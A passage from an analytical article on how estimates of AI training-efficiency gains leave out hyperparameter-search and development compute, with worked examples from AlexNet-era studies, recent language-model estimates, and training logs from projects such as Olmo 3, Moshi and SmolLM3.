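# Uncounted tuning and experimentation compute in estimates of AI training efficiency

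## What a fixed-score efficiency estimate counts

Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, over many passes through data until its outputs are good enough for the task. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). When the operation count is unknown, people use GPU-hours, the time graphics processors spent on training.

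The training compute needed for a given result falls over the years because researchers find better network designs, training methods and data. Researchers commonly measure this decline by choosing one benchmark score, finding the least compute any model needed to reach it in each year, and calculating how fast that amount shrinks. This gives a fixed-score estimate, usually reported as a halving time, the time in which the compute needed for the score falls by half. Some papers call this the efficiency doubling time.

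It is not obvious what "the compute needed" should include. Before a run begins, researchers have to choose hyperparameters, the settings that training itself does not adjust, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters), the batch size (how many examples feed into each update) and the weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero). Together with the architecture, the data, the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into updates) and the schedule, these settings make up the recipe. Researchers can rarely derive good values from theory, so they run a sweep, in which they train with several candidate values and keep the best. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) swept the learning rate for each architecture they studied, trying eight rates at each of eleven model sizes. This took 88 short runs per architecture,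 each on 5% of the amount of text that would make the best use of compute for a model of that size. At each size, the eight runs together used about 40% as much compute as one run on the full amount of text, and they set only one hyperparameter.

Fixed-score estimates usually count only the final run, which is the run that produces the released or reported model, including all its stages. Search compute is the compute developers use to try out hyperparameters and recipes and choose those for the final run. Development compute includes search compute as well as failed runs, debugging, exploratory work and ablations (runs that remove one component to see what it contributed). The development multiplier, *k*, is total compute (development plus final run) divided by the final run's compute, so a project that uses three units on development for every unit in its final run has *k* = 4.

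### The AlexNet measurement

The model case is a study from OpenAI. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, took as their target the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. The benchmark was ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and the score was 79.1% top-5 accuracy, meaning that the right label is among the model's five best guesses 79.1% of the time. They then trained later architectures on the same data and noted when each one first matched AlexNet. The compute charged to a model is a product of three numbers:

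training compute = FLOP per image × images per epoch × epochs needed to reach the score

An epoch is one pass through the training set of 1.28 million images. Hernandez and Brown used open-source versions of most architectures, with the hyperparameters that came with them. The following table gives their numbers for AlexNet and for each later model that set a new low for training compute.

| Model | Year | Epochs to reach the score | Billion FLOP per image | Training compute (10^15 FLOP) | Gain over AlexNet |
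|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 266.1 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 61.4 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 24.0 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 12.9 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 10.8 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 6.0 | 44× |

The models reduced training compute in different ways. GoogLeNet does more arithmetic per image than AlexNet but reaches AlexNet's accuracy in 8 epochs, while most of ShuffleNet's reduction comes from doing less arithmetic per image. Newer models did not always need less compute. VGG-11, a 2014 design that ends up more accurate than AlexNet, needed 367.7 units to reach AlexNet's level. The trend includes only models that set a new record for the least compute needed.

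Hernandez and Brown label their compute column in teraflop/s-days, but the label looks like a mistake. One teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^16 FLOP. The column lists 266.1 for AlexNet. Multiplying out AlexNet's row, with a factor of three for the usual assumption that the backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass, gives 2.66 × 10^17 FLOP, or about 3.1 teraflop/s-days. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, put AlexNet's original run at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, the same order of magnitude. The ratio of 44 is the same in either unit.

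A 44-fold drop is about five and a half halvings. Over the seven years from 2012 to 2019, that is one halving every 15 months or a little more, close to the 16 months Hernandez and Brown state. For a higher target, the accuracy of the ResNet-50 classifier, they found a tenfold drop in four years and a halving time of 17 months. The compute needed for English-to-French translation fell faster, by a factor of 61 in three years.

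Hernandez and Brown's comparison of two versions of OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, shows how much an efficiency estimate can depend on what the compute figures include. The second version, trained from scratch, reached the same skill two months later with a fifth of the compute, a halving every 25 days. But the original was trained over ten months, while the game's rules changed about every two weeks. Hernandez and Brown warn that these changes account for some of the extra compute, though the share is hard to determine. The rerun also needed no "surgery", the alterations made to the network partway through the original training. The original figure therefore includes some of the compute used to develop the recipe that the rerun started with, so the factor of five doesn't measure algorithmic improvement alone.

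For image classification, the comparison is at least consistent, because it leaves out development compute at both ends. Hernandez and Brown list among their limitations that the analysis covers "the final training run cost for an optimized model rather than total development costs". Some new methods narrow the gap between the final run and the whole project because they train stably and well over a much wider range of hyperparameters, so developers waste fewer runs. Architecture search, in which a program tries out many network designs, widens the gap, and EfficientNet, the last row of the table, came out of such a search. Hernandez and Brown thought a quantitative analysis of both effects would be very informative but beyond the scope of their paper.

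Some of the compute they used in their own work is missing from the formula. To check the suggested hyperparameters, they scanned three initial learning rates and three amounts of total decay on the ResNet-18 classifier, and the suggested values performed best. ResNet-18's figure does not include the compute for this scan. They also tried a few times to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalization, a technique that keeps the signals inside a network in a steady range, but could not get the model to learn. This hints at why a method can be worth more than the compute it saves in the final run, though a few failed attempts are not enough to estimate how much more.

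Later accounts tend to omit the caveat. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), a paper on how falling costs spread AI capabilities, restates the result as a 97.7% reduction in the compute required to train a classifier to AlexNet's level. The arithmetic is right (1 − 1/44), but the wording does not distinguish the compute used in the final run from the compute used in the whole project.

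### Where the estimates stand now

The 44-fold figure covers image classifiers only up to 2019. Erdil and Besiroglu later fitted a statistical model to published results in the same field and found a halving time of nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. They also calculated that the pace found by the 2020 method could vary about tenfold depending on whether the target score is easy or hard. They estimated compute from each model's architecture, dataset size and number of epochs, so their figures also cover only the reported training run. They excluded models that involve architecture search because they thought these probably scale differently, which removes some of the cases where the uncounted compute is likely to be largest.

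For language models, current estimates are much higher and much less certain. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper from the research institute Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one capability scale. They estimated how capability rises with compute within three families of Meta's Llama models, where the recipe stays the same as compute grows, and attributed the remaining improvement over time to better algorithms. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, halving every four to five months. The estimate ranges from no decline to a fiftyfold decline a year, depending on which Llama family is used to measure the effect of compute. They also tried the literal fixed-score method, tracking models that reached the same narrow band of capability with less and less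 compute. This gave reductions of 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median around 10-fold, and they consider it quite unreliable.

These estimates count only the compute used in the final training run. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models, which learn from the outputs of another model, because distillation and large amounts of synthetic data bring in compute from outside that run. Sweeps and failed runs also use compute outside the final run, and the FLOP figures do not include it.

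The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published a still faster estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper takes models from 2023 to 2025 and, at each capability level, fits a line through those that reached the level with less training compute than any earlier model. The training compute needed falls 16-fold a year at the median across levels and about 60-fold in a weighted average, which correspond to halving times of 2.9 and 2 months. Overall, the author expects a 20-fold drop in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The compute data mostly cover pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text. The paper lists the missing post-training compute and inference compute (what a model uses when it answers) among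 its limitations, but it doesn't list development compute. The author includes distilled models, arguing that existing models will by default help to train later ones. That is reasonable for estimating how soon others can catch up, but it leaves out the compute used to produce the teacher model.

Gundlach and colleagues trained tiny models themselves, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, using old and new recipes, and measured how much compute each recipe needed to reach a fixed prediction error. They extrapolated the results to the scale of 2023 and added a published estimate for one innovation they did not test. In the paper's current revision, the gains since 2012 come to a factor of 3,360, or about 2.1-fold a year. An earlier study by Ho and other co-authors, published in 2024 and based on reported results from hundreds of models, had estimated a factor of 22,000 for the same period. Gundlach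 and colleagues' ratio counts only the operations in the training runs being compared. It excludes the 88-run sweeps, and the paper's compute statement covers the "final experiments", which took three days on eight GPUs.

Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling measure something different from training efficiency, though the two often appear together. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the cost of running a model at a given benchmark score and attributed about a threefold yearly improvement to algorithms. Their calculation does not include training compute. Forecasters nonetheless combine the two kinds of measure. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives half the weight in its efficiency estimate to the decline in inference prices and a sixth to each of three other measures.

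Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what is called algorithmic progress might be improvements in data quality, and that the term may be a misnomer. If so, the compute developers use to filter text, generate it and test mixtures of it is part of the compute needed for progress, as is the compute used for learning-rate sweeps, and final-run figures omit both.

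### Missing compute and unequal tuning

These comparisons can go wrong in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both involve hyperparameters. The count may omit the compute used for hyperparameter search. The models may also have had unequal amounts of tuning, so that a carefully tuned new method is compared with a baseline (the older or standard method it has to beat) running on poor settings.

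Suppose an old method needs 300 units of compute to reach the target score with settings copied from a tutorial, and 100 units with the best settings. A new method, well tuned, needs 50. The published gain is sixfold, while the gain between the two methods at their best is twofold. Both final runs are fully counted. Adding the search compute would not correct the comparison, since it would raise the new method's total and leave the old method's at 300. Tuning the old method properly would correct it, but would take more search compute.

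Unequal tuning can also push an estimate down. Hernandez and Brown point out that in their data only AlexNet had been heavily optimized for AlexNet-level performance. Developers had tuned the later models for final accuracy, and Hernandez and Brown did little to adapt them beyond smoothing the learning-rate schedule. They also believed that their version of AlexNet started from better initial parameter values than the original. Both points suggest that the estimate of 44 is too low. However, EfficientNet did get some help, because its four-epoch result comes from runs that shortened the warm-up, the period when the learning rate gradually rises, from the usual five epochs to one.

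In the language-model experiments, by contrast, the older design may have been tuned too little. Gundlach and colleagues ran matched learning-rate sweeps for the LSTM and its successor, the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. But they found very little literature on how to scale LSTMs, compared with years of collective work on scaling Transformers, and they acknowledge that extensive sweeps at every model size might improve the LSTM's results. That would shrink their estimate of progress, even with no change in how they count compute.

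## How uncounted search compute changes the estimated rate

Leaving out development compute always makes a score look cheaper to reach than it was. It distorts the speed at which the cost falls only if the development multiplier changed along the way. With *C* for the final run's compute and *T* for the total,

T = k × C

If *k* = 4 for every project in a series, total compute is four times the published figure throughout, so a 44-fold drop in *C* is also a 44-fold drop in *T*. The same is true for any constant *k*, even 400.

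Now let *k* change. Write *h* for the halving time in years, so that compute halves 1/*h* times a year, and suppose *k* doubles *g* times a year. Each doubling of *k* cancels one halving of *C*, which gives

1/h(total) = 1/h(final) − g

If *k* is falling, *g* is negative and total compute falls faster than final-run compute.

In Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet series, training compute fell by a factor of 44 over 84 months, which is 5.46 halvings, or one every 15.4 months. They did not record *k* for these models, so the multipliers in the table below are assumptions, chosen only to show how large the effect could be.

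| Assumed *k* in 2012 | Assumed *k* in 2019 | Fall in total compute | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| any value | the same value | 44× | 15.4 months |
| 2 | 5.6 | 15.7× | 21 months |
| 5.6 | 2 | 123× | 12 months |

In the second row, *k* grows 2.8-fold in seven years, so *g* is 0.21 doublings a year. Final-run compute halves 0.78 times a year. Subtracting leaves 0.57 halvings a year, or one every 21 months.

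To cancel the trend, *k* would have to grow 44-fold, say from 2 to 88. If *k* fell instead, total compute dropped by more than 44-fold, but *k* cannot be less than 1, so if AlexNet's multiplier was 2, the drop was at most 88-fold.

The same drift matters less when the trend is fast. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving every 8.9 months. A rise in *k* from 2 to 5.6 over those seven years would lengthen the halving time to 10.5 months.

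Other choices in the AlexNet measurement have effects of a similar size. Hernandez and Brown note that AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy, just short of its final 79.1%, after 62 of its 90 epochs. If its creators had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold and the halving time 17 months. A change in *k* of less than about 1.5-fold over the whole period would therefore be hard to distinguish from the effect of when AlexNet's creators happened to stop training.

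Counting search compute can also change which models set the records. EfficientNet needed 6.0 units of compute and ShuffleNet v2 needed 10.8, so EfficientNet keeps its record on total compute only if its multiplier was less than 1.8 times ShuffleNet's. That is doubtful because EfficientNet came out of an architecture search. Without EfficientNet, the compute needed fell 25-fold by 2018, still halving every 15.5 months over six years. If the series is extended to 2019 with no new record, the halving time is 18 months.

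### When the multiplier is likely to drift

There is a decent argument for expecting *k* to stay constant. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, note that algorithmic advances raise the value of research compute and training compute in the same proportion. A trial run is also a training run, so a method that halves the compute needed for the final run usually halves the compute needed for each trial. The multiplier then changes only if developers run more or fewer trials, or change the size of the trials relative to the final run.

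*k* may well rise or fall, since easier-to-tune methods cut the number of trials and architecture search adds to it. A company's *k* also has to fall if its final runs grow faster than its supply of chips.

Changes in researchers' incentives can also distort the estimated rate. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error in a game or simulation. It applied the fixed-score method by counting the samples, or steps of experience, an algorithm needs to reach a given score. On Atari games, sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months. The data came from published training curves, and most of the researchers who produced them aimed for a high final score and paid little attention to using few samples. Dorner reasons that this would matter little if it affected all publications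 equally, but would distort the trend if researchers came to care more about sample efficiency over time, "which has arguably happened".

Dorner is somewhat reassured that the fitted lines do not seem to underestimate by much how many samples the early algorithms used, but this is weak evidence against a bias. The fit would reveal a sudden change in researchers' habits. A bias that grows or shrinks by a steady percentage each year, however, changes the slope of the whole line, as *g* does in the formula above, so the early points still lie close to it.

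### Replication cost and discovery cost

Replication compute is what someone who already has the training recipe needs to reach the score. Final-run figures understate it only slightly, since people still lose some runs to bugs and check a few settings themselves. Discovery compute is what the field used to become able to reach the score at all, including sweeps, failed runs and tests of ideas that didn't work.

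The comparison of the two versions of OpenAI Five mixes search compute with replication compute, because the rerun included only replication. Dorner mentions that the rerun took less than a third as long as the original, and uses the case to warn that the number of samples used to train a final agent can be far smaller than the total its developers used.

The compute needed to replicate a result is easy to plot over time. The compute needed to discover it is harder to plot, because the field's cumulative search compute can only go up. To get a curve that can fall, one has to estimate how much search and training compute a team would need to reach the score if it knew only what was public in a given year. Hernandez and Brown considered a similar question, what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a large amount of compute, but dropped it because nobody can observe the answer. They suggested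 that smart physicists and mathematicians who had never encountered modern machine learning could stand in for such a team if they worked without access to modern results, but judged that this would be very expensive.

Replication cost is the right measure for forecasting when a small group could train a model as good as one that exists today, provided the group can get the recipe. The estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suit this kind of forecast, although a lagging company that has to work out a secret recipe for itself will need more compute than they indicate. Forecasting how far a given research budget will move the frontier requires discovery cost, and a fall in final-run compute can be a poor guide to it. In the table's second row, final runs came to need 44 times less compute, while whole projects came to need only about 16 times less.

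### Sharing one search among many training runs

In practice most search is neither free nor paid for in full by each user. If a search of size *S* yields a recipe that people use for *n* trainings, each costing *C*, the average cost of a training is

C + S/n

If *S* equals the compute of three final runs, the total compute per training run is 4*C* when the recipe is used once, 1.3*C* when it is used ten times, and 1.03*C* when it is used a hundred times. The learning-rate sweep by Gundlach and colleagues took about 40% of the compute of a full run, so it would add about 40% to the compute for a single full run, or about 4% to each of ten.

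Publishing a recipe raises *n* quickly because others can use it without repeating the search. Hernandez and Brown got most of their recipes this way, as does any student who downloads the same open-source files. A company that keeps its recipe secret can spread *S* only over its own models. If a rival then repeats the search, the field's total should include the compute used in both searches.

Dorner notes that hyperparameters, unlike insights, often do not carry over to new settings. Someone who takes a recipe to a new dataset or a much larger model therefore has to do some extra search *s*, and the compute required becomes *C* + *s* + *S*/*n*. On a benchmark that stays the same for years, *s* is close to zero. This is one reason a fixed-score estimate can understate the compute needed to use the same methods in a new setting.

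People have been training AlexNet since 2012, so its *S*/*n* is now tiny, while a method published last month has an *n* of one or two. Estimating a trend from each method's *S*/*n* as of today would therefore make new methods look compute-intensive and progress look slow. A fairer comparison counts uses over the same window for every method, such as trainings in the first two years after publication.

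A different problem arises when several models share the same search. Suppose a developer uses 300 units of compute on a search and then trains three models with the resulting recipe, in final runs of 100, 50 and 25 units.

| Model | Final run | Whole search charged to each | Equal shares | Shares in proportion to final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 400 | 200 | 271 |
| Medium | 50 | 350 | 150 | 136 |
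| Small | 25 | 325 | 125 | 68 |
| Sum | 175 | 1,075 | 475 | 475 |

The developer used 475 units of compute. Counting the whole search toward every model counts it three times and more than doubles the total. Dividing the search among the models, either equally or in proportion to their final runs, gives the right total, but the two methods give different multipliers. With equal shares, *k* is 2 for the large model, 3 for the medium one and 5 for the small one. If the developer releases the models in that order, *k* seems to rise even though there was only one search. Proportional shares give all three models a *k* of 2.7, so they are safer for estimating a trend. The small model's figure of 325 is still useful as the compute needed to build that model alone, if the search could not have been any smaller, but it should not be added to the figures for the other two.

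EfficientNet uses residual connections (shortcuts that let signals skip layers), which earlier researchers had developed for other networks. Anyone totaling the field's search compute should therefore count each search once, in the year it happened, and attribute to a new record only the search done since the previous one.

### Whether better tuning counts as progress

One objection is that good hyperparameters are themselves algorithmic progress. A learning-rate schedule that halves training time also halves the compute needed from then on, just as a better architecture could. The usual reply is that the schedule would have helped the old model too, so the new model should not get the credit.

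Both can be right, because they measure different things. In the earlier example, an old method needs 300 units of compute with copied settings and 100 with the best ones, and a new method needs 50. The compute practitioners use has fallen sixfold. If nobody knew the better settings when the old method came out, the whole sixfold drop reflects progress in the field's knowledge, though the new method accounts for only a factor of two and the better settings for the other factor of three. If the settings were already known, or an afternoon's sweep would have found them, the figure of 300 only reflects poor tuning of the old method, and the field's progress was also twofold.

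With little discussion, Hernandez and Brown define scaling up a 2012 model to include more compute, more parameters, more data "and some tuning, but nothing more clever than that". They therefore attribute gains from routine tuning to compute and count only the remaining gains as algorithmic progress.

Differences in tuning are hard to keep out of efficiency estimates. "Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" used a smoother learning-rate schedule for every model except AlexNet. This change often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four without meaningfully affecting final performance. It would probably have helped AlexNet less, because smoothing mostly speeds up early learning and the target is AlexNet's accuracy at the end of training. But if it had halved the compute AlexNet needed, the estimated 44-fold gain would shrink to 22-fold, and the time for required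 compute to halve would lengthen to about 19 months.

In a starker case described by Dorner, Rainbow, a game-playing algorithm from 2017, became more than ten times as sample-efficient on a set of Atari games when other researchers retuned it to learn from little data. Two of the most efficient results of 2019 were essentially Rainbow with new hyperparameters, and Dorner takes them as a sign of renewed attention to the problem more than of conceptual progress. The retuned versions also update the network more often for each sample, and Dorner cites a 32-fold increase in compute per sample for one of them. If the tenfold and 32-fold figures describe the same setting, total compute rose about threefold, so compute efficiency fell while sample efficiency improved.

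Whether a finding carries over to other models seems to matter more than whether it is a hyperparameter. A rule such as "lower the learning rate smoothly" helps with many models, including future ones, so it acts much like an algorithm. The best learning rate for one network at one batch size is of little use elsewhere. Dorner expects diminishing returns from tuning and warns that progress could slow significantly if tuning produced much of the recent gain.

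AlgoPerf, a benchmark that times how fast training algorithms reach fixed targets, avoids the dispute with two sets of rules. In the original version, described in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), an externally tuned algorithm gets twenty trials to find its best settings. A self-tuning algorithm must choose its settings within the timed run, but gets three times the usual time limit to compensate. Good defaults then count as part of the method, and any search the algorithm does is included in its measured time, so *k* is 1 for the timed run. The organizers have since reduced the self-tuning limit to 1.5 times the usual one, according to *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026). Neither set of rules includes the compute used to develop the algorithm.

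### Research compute as an input

Economists who model AI progress usually keep search compute out of the efficiency measure and treat it as an input to research. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed for a given capability. They count experimental compute as part of research effort, along with human labour and the compute AI systems use while helping with research. The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. In their rough calibration, efficiency and effort both triple every year, so the return is 1.

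In this kind of model, final-run compute is the right measure of efficiency. Putting total compute in the efficiency term and experimental compute in the effort term would count the same search twice. The growth of search still matters, because if experiments grow faster than the model assumes, so does effort, and the return is lower. Cunningham and colleagues found estimates of research compute spending for several companies but no series over time, and they ask companies to publish one. They also quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running models to write code) had grown 100-fold in six months. Development compute as defined here covers only training-related work, so *k* would include none of this growth.

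Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make experimental compute the only input. They use a standard equation from growth economics,

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* experimental compute. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how much harder ideas become to find as *A* rises. After a while, *A* grows at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. To get a forecast from total compute alone, they assume that experimental and training compute grow in proportion, which amounts to a constant *k*. An appendix gives the error if they do not:

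(s_E − (λ/β) × s_C) × (growth rate of C − growth rate of E)

Here *s_E* and *s_C* are the shares of compute that go to experiments and to training. The error vanishes if either bracket is zero. Whitfill and colleagues find both conditions plausible, but their own numbers conflict with the one on the shares. They borrow an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, so that condition requires training to take about half of all compute, whereas in another appendix they assume it takes a tenth. With that share, the left-hand bracket is about 0.8, so the forecast depends on a steady *k*. Each percentage point by which experiment compute outgrows training compute lowers the predicted growth in effective compute (efficiency times training compute) by about 0.8 of a point.

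Whitfill and Wu also assume a constant ratio, but a very different one. Based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, they set research compute at one third of training compute for four companies over eleven years. This gives a *k* of 1.33, whereas a training share of one tenth gives a *k* of 10. They find that researchers' labour can easily replace research compute if the input is raw compute (an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, where anything above 1 means that one can largely stand in for the other), but not if the input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models (an estimate of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero). They define that number as research compute divided by training compute, times a constant, so in the notation used here it is proportional to *k* − 1. Assuming a constant ratio therefore holds the number fixed in their data,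 and they warn that this second result "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed much.

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits five decades of AI research output with an elasticity of 0.2 for computing resources and 0.8 for labour. At those values, ten times the compute would multiply research output by only about 1.6. The paper leaves open how much compute went to AI research, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves a full accounting of compute's roles in research to future work.

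Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to doubt that experiments drive the trend. They argue that many measured efficiency gains may come from larger training runs, because some methods help only at scale, and the compute budgets of notable models have grown about fourfold a year. If experiments and final runs have grown in step, as the constant-*k* models assume, both explanations fit the historical trend equally well. Only data from periods or companies in which *k* changed could distinguish them.

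## Search costs measured in project logs

Training logs give the most direct measure of *k*. They record how long each run lasted and how many GPUs it used, but the person counting must still decide which runs were final. Only a handful of developers have published such a count, and they define final runs differently.

The most detailed count covers Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) report in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that the project used 8.34 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Final runs took 1.49 million of these and development took 6.85 million, or 82.2%, which makes *k* about 5.6.

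Olmo 3's training began with pretraining on general text, followed by mid-training on smaller, more carefully chosen collections. Supervised fine-tuning then trained the model on example answers, and preference optimization trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote many answers to problems with checkable solutions, and training reinforced whatever led to the correct ones. Some GPUs generated the answers while others updated the model, so the log lists the two uses separately.

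| Stage | Final runs (thousand GPU-hours) | Total (thousand GPU-hours) | Development share | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,285 | 4,074 | 68.5% | 3.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62 | 2,481 | 97.5% | 40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21 | 300 | 92.9% | 14 |
| Preference optimization | 1.9 | 67 | 97.1% | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning, updates | 36 | 503 | 92.9% | 14 |
| Reinforcement learning, generation | 80 | 910 | 91.3% | 11 |
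| All stages | 1,485 | 8,335 | 82.2% | 5.6 |

A stage can have a high multiplier and still use little compute. Preference optimization has a *k* of 35 but accounts for only 1% of development compute, because its final runs are tiny. Pretraining has the lowest *k* but accounts for 41%. Mid-training and data mixing account for 35%, and reinforcement learning for 19%.

Even with complete logs, it can be unclear what belongs to the final run. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the team ran one stage of fine-tuning twice, at different learning rates, and merged the resulting models. Both runs count as final because both went into the released model, even though together they resemble a very small sweep.

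Synthetic data makes a bigger difference. The team used another 4.9 million GPU-hours on a supercomputer with AMD chips to generate training examples and filter out problems that were too easy. Someone who downloads the finished dataset does not need to repeat this work. Morrison and colleagues leave these GPU-hours out of the 82.2% because an hour on one of these chips is not comparable to an hour on an H100. They estimate the emissions from this work at 675 tonnes of CO2, slightly more than the 647 tonnes for all the final runs. Since they use the same conversion factors throughout, emissions can be used to compare energy use. Measured this way, *k* is 5.3 without the synthetic data. It rises to 6.3 if data generation counts as development and falls to 3.1 if it counts as part of the final runs.

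### Why new kinds of model need more development

Moshi is a 7-billion-parameter model that holds spoken conversations in real time. The French laboratory Kyutai developed it over nine months and shared its records with outside researchers. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,534 logged training runs from the project. The project used 3.26 million GPU-hours, about 40% as much as Olmo 3. Less than 4% of that went to the final runs, so the total was more than 25 times the compute of the final runs (*k* > 25). Design and tuning took 71% of the compute, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and ablations and safety analyses 11%.

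The multiplier differs greatly between Moshi's parts. Moshi starts from a text-only language model, which Kyutai trained from scratch by fairly standard methods. Total compute was about 6.5 times the final run for that model and about 40 times for the main speech model. López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute the difference to the speech model's novelty. Developers of language models can draw on years of published work, including scaling laws, which predict a large model's performance from small ones, so they can test most ideas with little compute. Kyutai had no comparable body of work on speech-to-speech models and had to do more of its testing at or near full size.

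A third part of Moshi gives some support to this explanation. After designing and training the main model, Kyutai built a data generator to produce practice conversations. The generator is a variant of the main model with slightly different later stages of training. In the main model's post-training, when it learned to take turns in conversation, the final run used 0.9% of the compute, which gives a *k* of about 110. For the data generator, the final run used 10.6%, which gives a *k* of about 9. In fine-tuning, the last stage, the drop in *k* is smaller, from 50 to 12. The same team built both parts with much the same architecture, so the most likely reason for the difference is that Kyutai reused the main model's search when it built the generator.

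The comparison with the standard language model is less certain. Kyutai supplied detailed logs for the newer parts but only two totals for the language model, one for development and one for the final run. If the development total leaves out early debugging or abandoned ideas, the true multiplier is higher than 6.5. López-Rauhut and colleagues also note that Kyutai was a new laboratory with no earlier projects to build on. An established laboratory would have done some of this work before the project began, so the work would not appear in the project's logs.

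Novelty matters partly because it affects how many trials a team runs and how large they are. Roughly,

k − 1 = number of development runs × (average compute per development run ÷ compute of the final run)

In the oldest detailed log, *k* is about 2,000. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) covers every training job behind LISA, a 2018 model that analyses the grammar of sentences. Training the model once took 120 GPU-hours. Over 172 days, the team ran 123 small hyperparameter searches, which comprised 4,789 jobs and used 239,942 GPU-hours. An average job took about 50 GPU-hours, or two fifths of a full training run. A team can run thousands of trials at this scale when the final model needs only five days on one GPU.

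SmolLM3 is close to the other extreme. It is a 3-billion-parameter language model from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open models. According to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), the main pretraining run took 276,480 GPU-hours, while ablations, debugging and a restart took 161,280, so *k* is about 1.6. The team ran more than 100 ablations, most of them small. A typical one used a 1-billion-parameter model and took a day and a half on eight GPUs, about a thousandth of the main run's compute. Others trained the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens (word fragments), compared with 11 trillion in the main run.

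Another reason the multiplier is low is that the team started with a working recipe from the previous SmolLM, a standard architecture, and a strong dataset. Hugging Face warns that ablations require substantial compute for developers who lack a proven recipe or want to try new architectures.

SmolLM3's figure is also incomplete. It includes trials for mid-training but not for the later stages, which in Olmo 3 had multipliers of 11 or more. The denominator omits a further 100 billion tokens of training that Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* describes, done after the main run to teach the model to handle longer texts. This is about 1% of the main run's tokens, so including it would barely change *k*. The playbook's cost table lists 15 days of pretraining ablations, but its text mentions 20. Using 20 days would change *k* slightly more, to 1.7.

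### How runs fail

Of the 3,534 runs in Moshi's logs, 1,472 (42%) failed, but these used only about 10% of the project's compute. A failed run used about 220 GPU-hours on average, or a little over a day on one eight-GPU machine.

Failed runs used little compute because the team usually noticed the problem early and cancelled the run. Typical causes were bugs, wrong settings and bad combinations of hyperparameters, many of which show up soon after a run starts. Only four of the 1,472 failed runs used more than one GPU-year (8,760 GPU-hours).

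There were only 80 ablations, but 13 of them each used more than one GPU-year. The average ablation used about 4,500 GPU-hours, roughly 20 times as much as the average failed run, because an ablation has to run long enough to show whether removing a component makes a difference. Most of the ablation compute went to repeating parts of pretraining, usually after the final model was finished.

The same pattern holds for the project's newer parts as a whole, where 13% of runs used 89% of the compute, and 19 runs, about 0.5% of the total, used 30%. An estimate of *k* based on the number of runs would therefore be nearly useless, and a log that left out a few of the largest runs could be badly wrong even if it included thousands of small ones.

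A failure can also use a lot of compute if it appears late. Hugging Face had trained SmolLM3 on a trillion tokens when it had to start again because of a problem that had not shown up in smaller runs. The restart and related debugging took 46,080 GPU-hours, or 29% of development compute in the cost table. That includes three days on 384 GPUs, about the time the main run needed for a trillion tokens. Those three days used as much compute as 125 average failed runs at Kyutai.

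Another laboratory might log as search some of the runs that López-Rauhut and colleagues class as failed. Their category covers runs that performed too badly to help choose hyperparameters. But when a learning rate makes training collapse, developers learn to avoid it, which is one purpose of a sweep. Classing such runs as failed lowers the share of development counted as search but does not change *k*.

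### The disputed figure for earlier OLMo models

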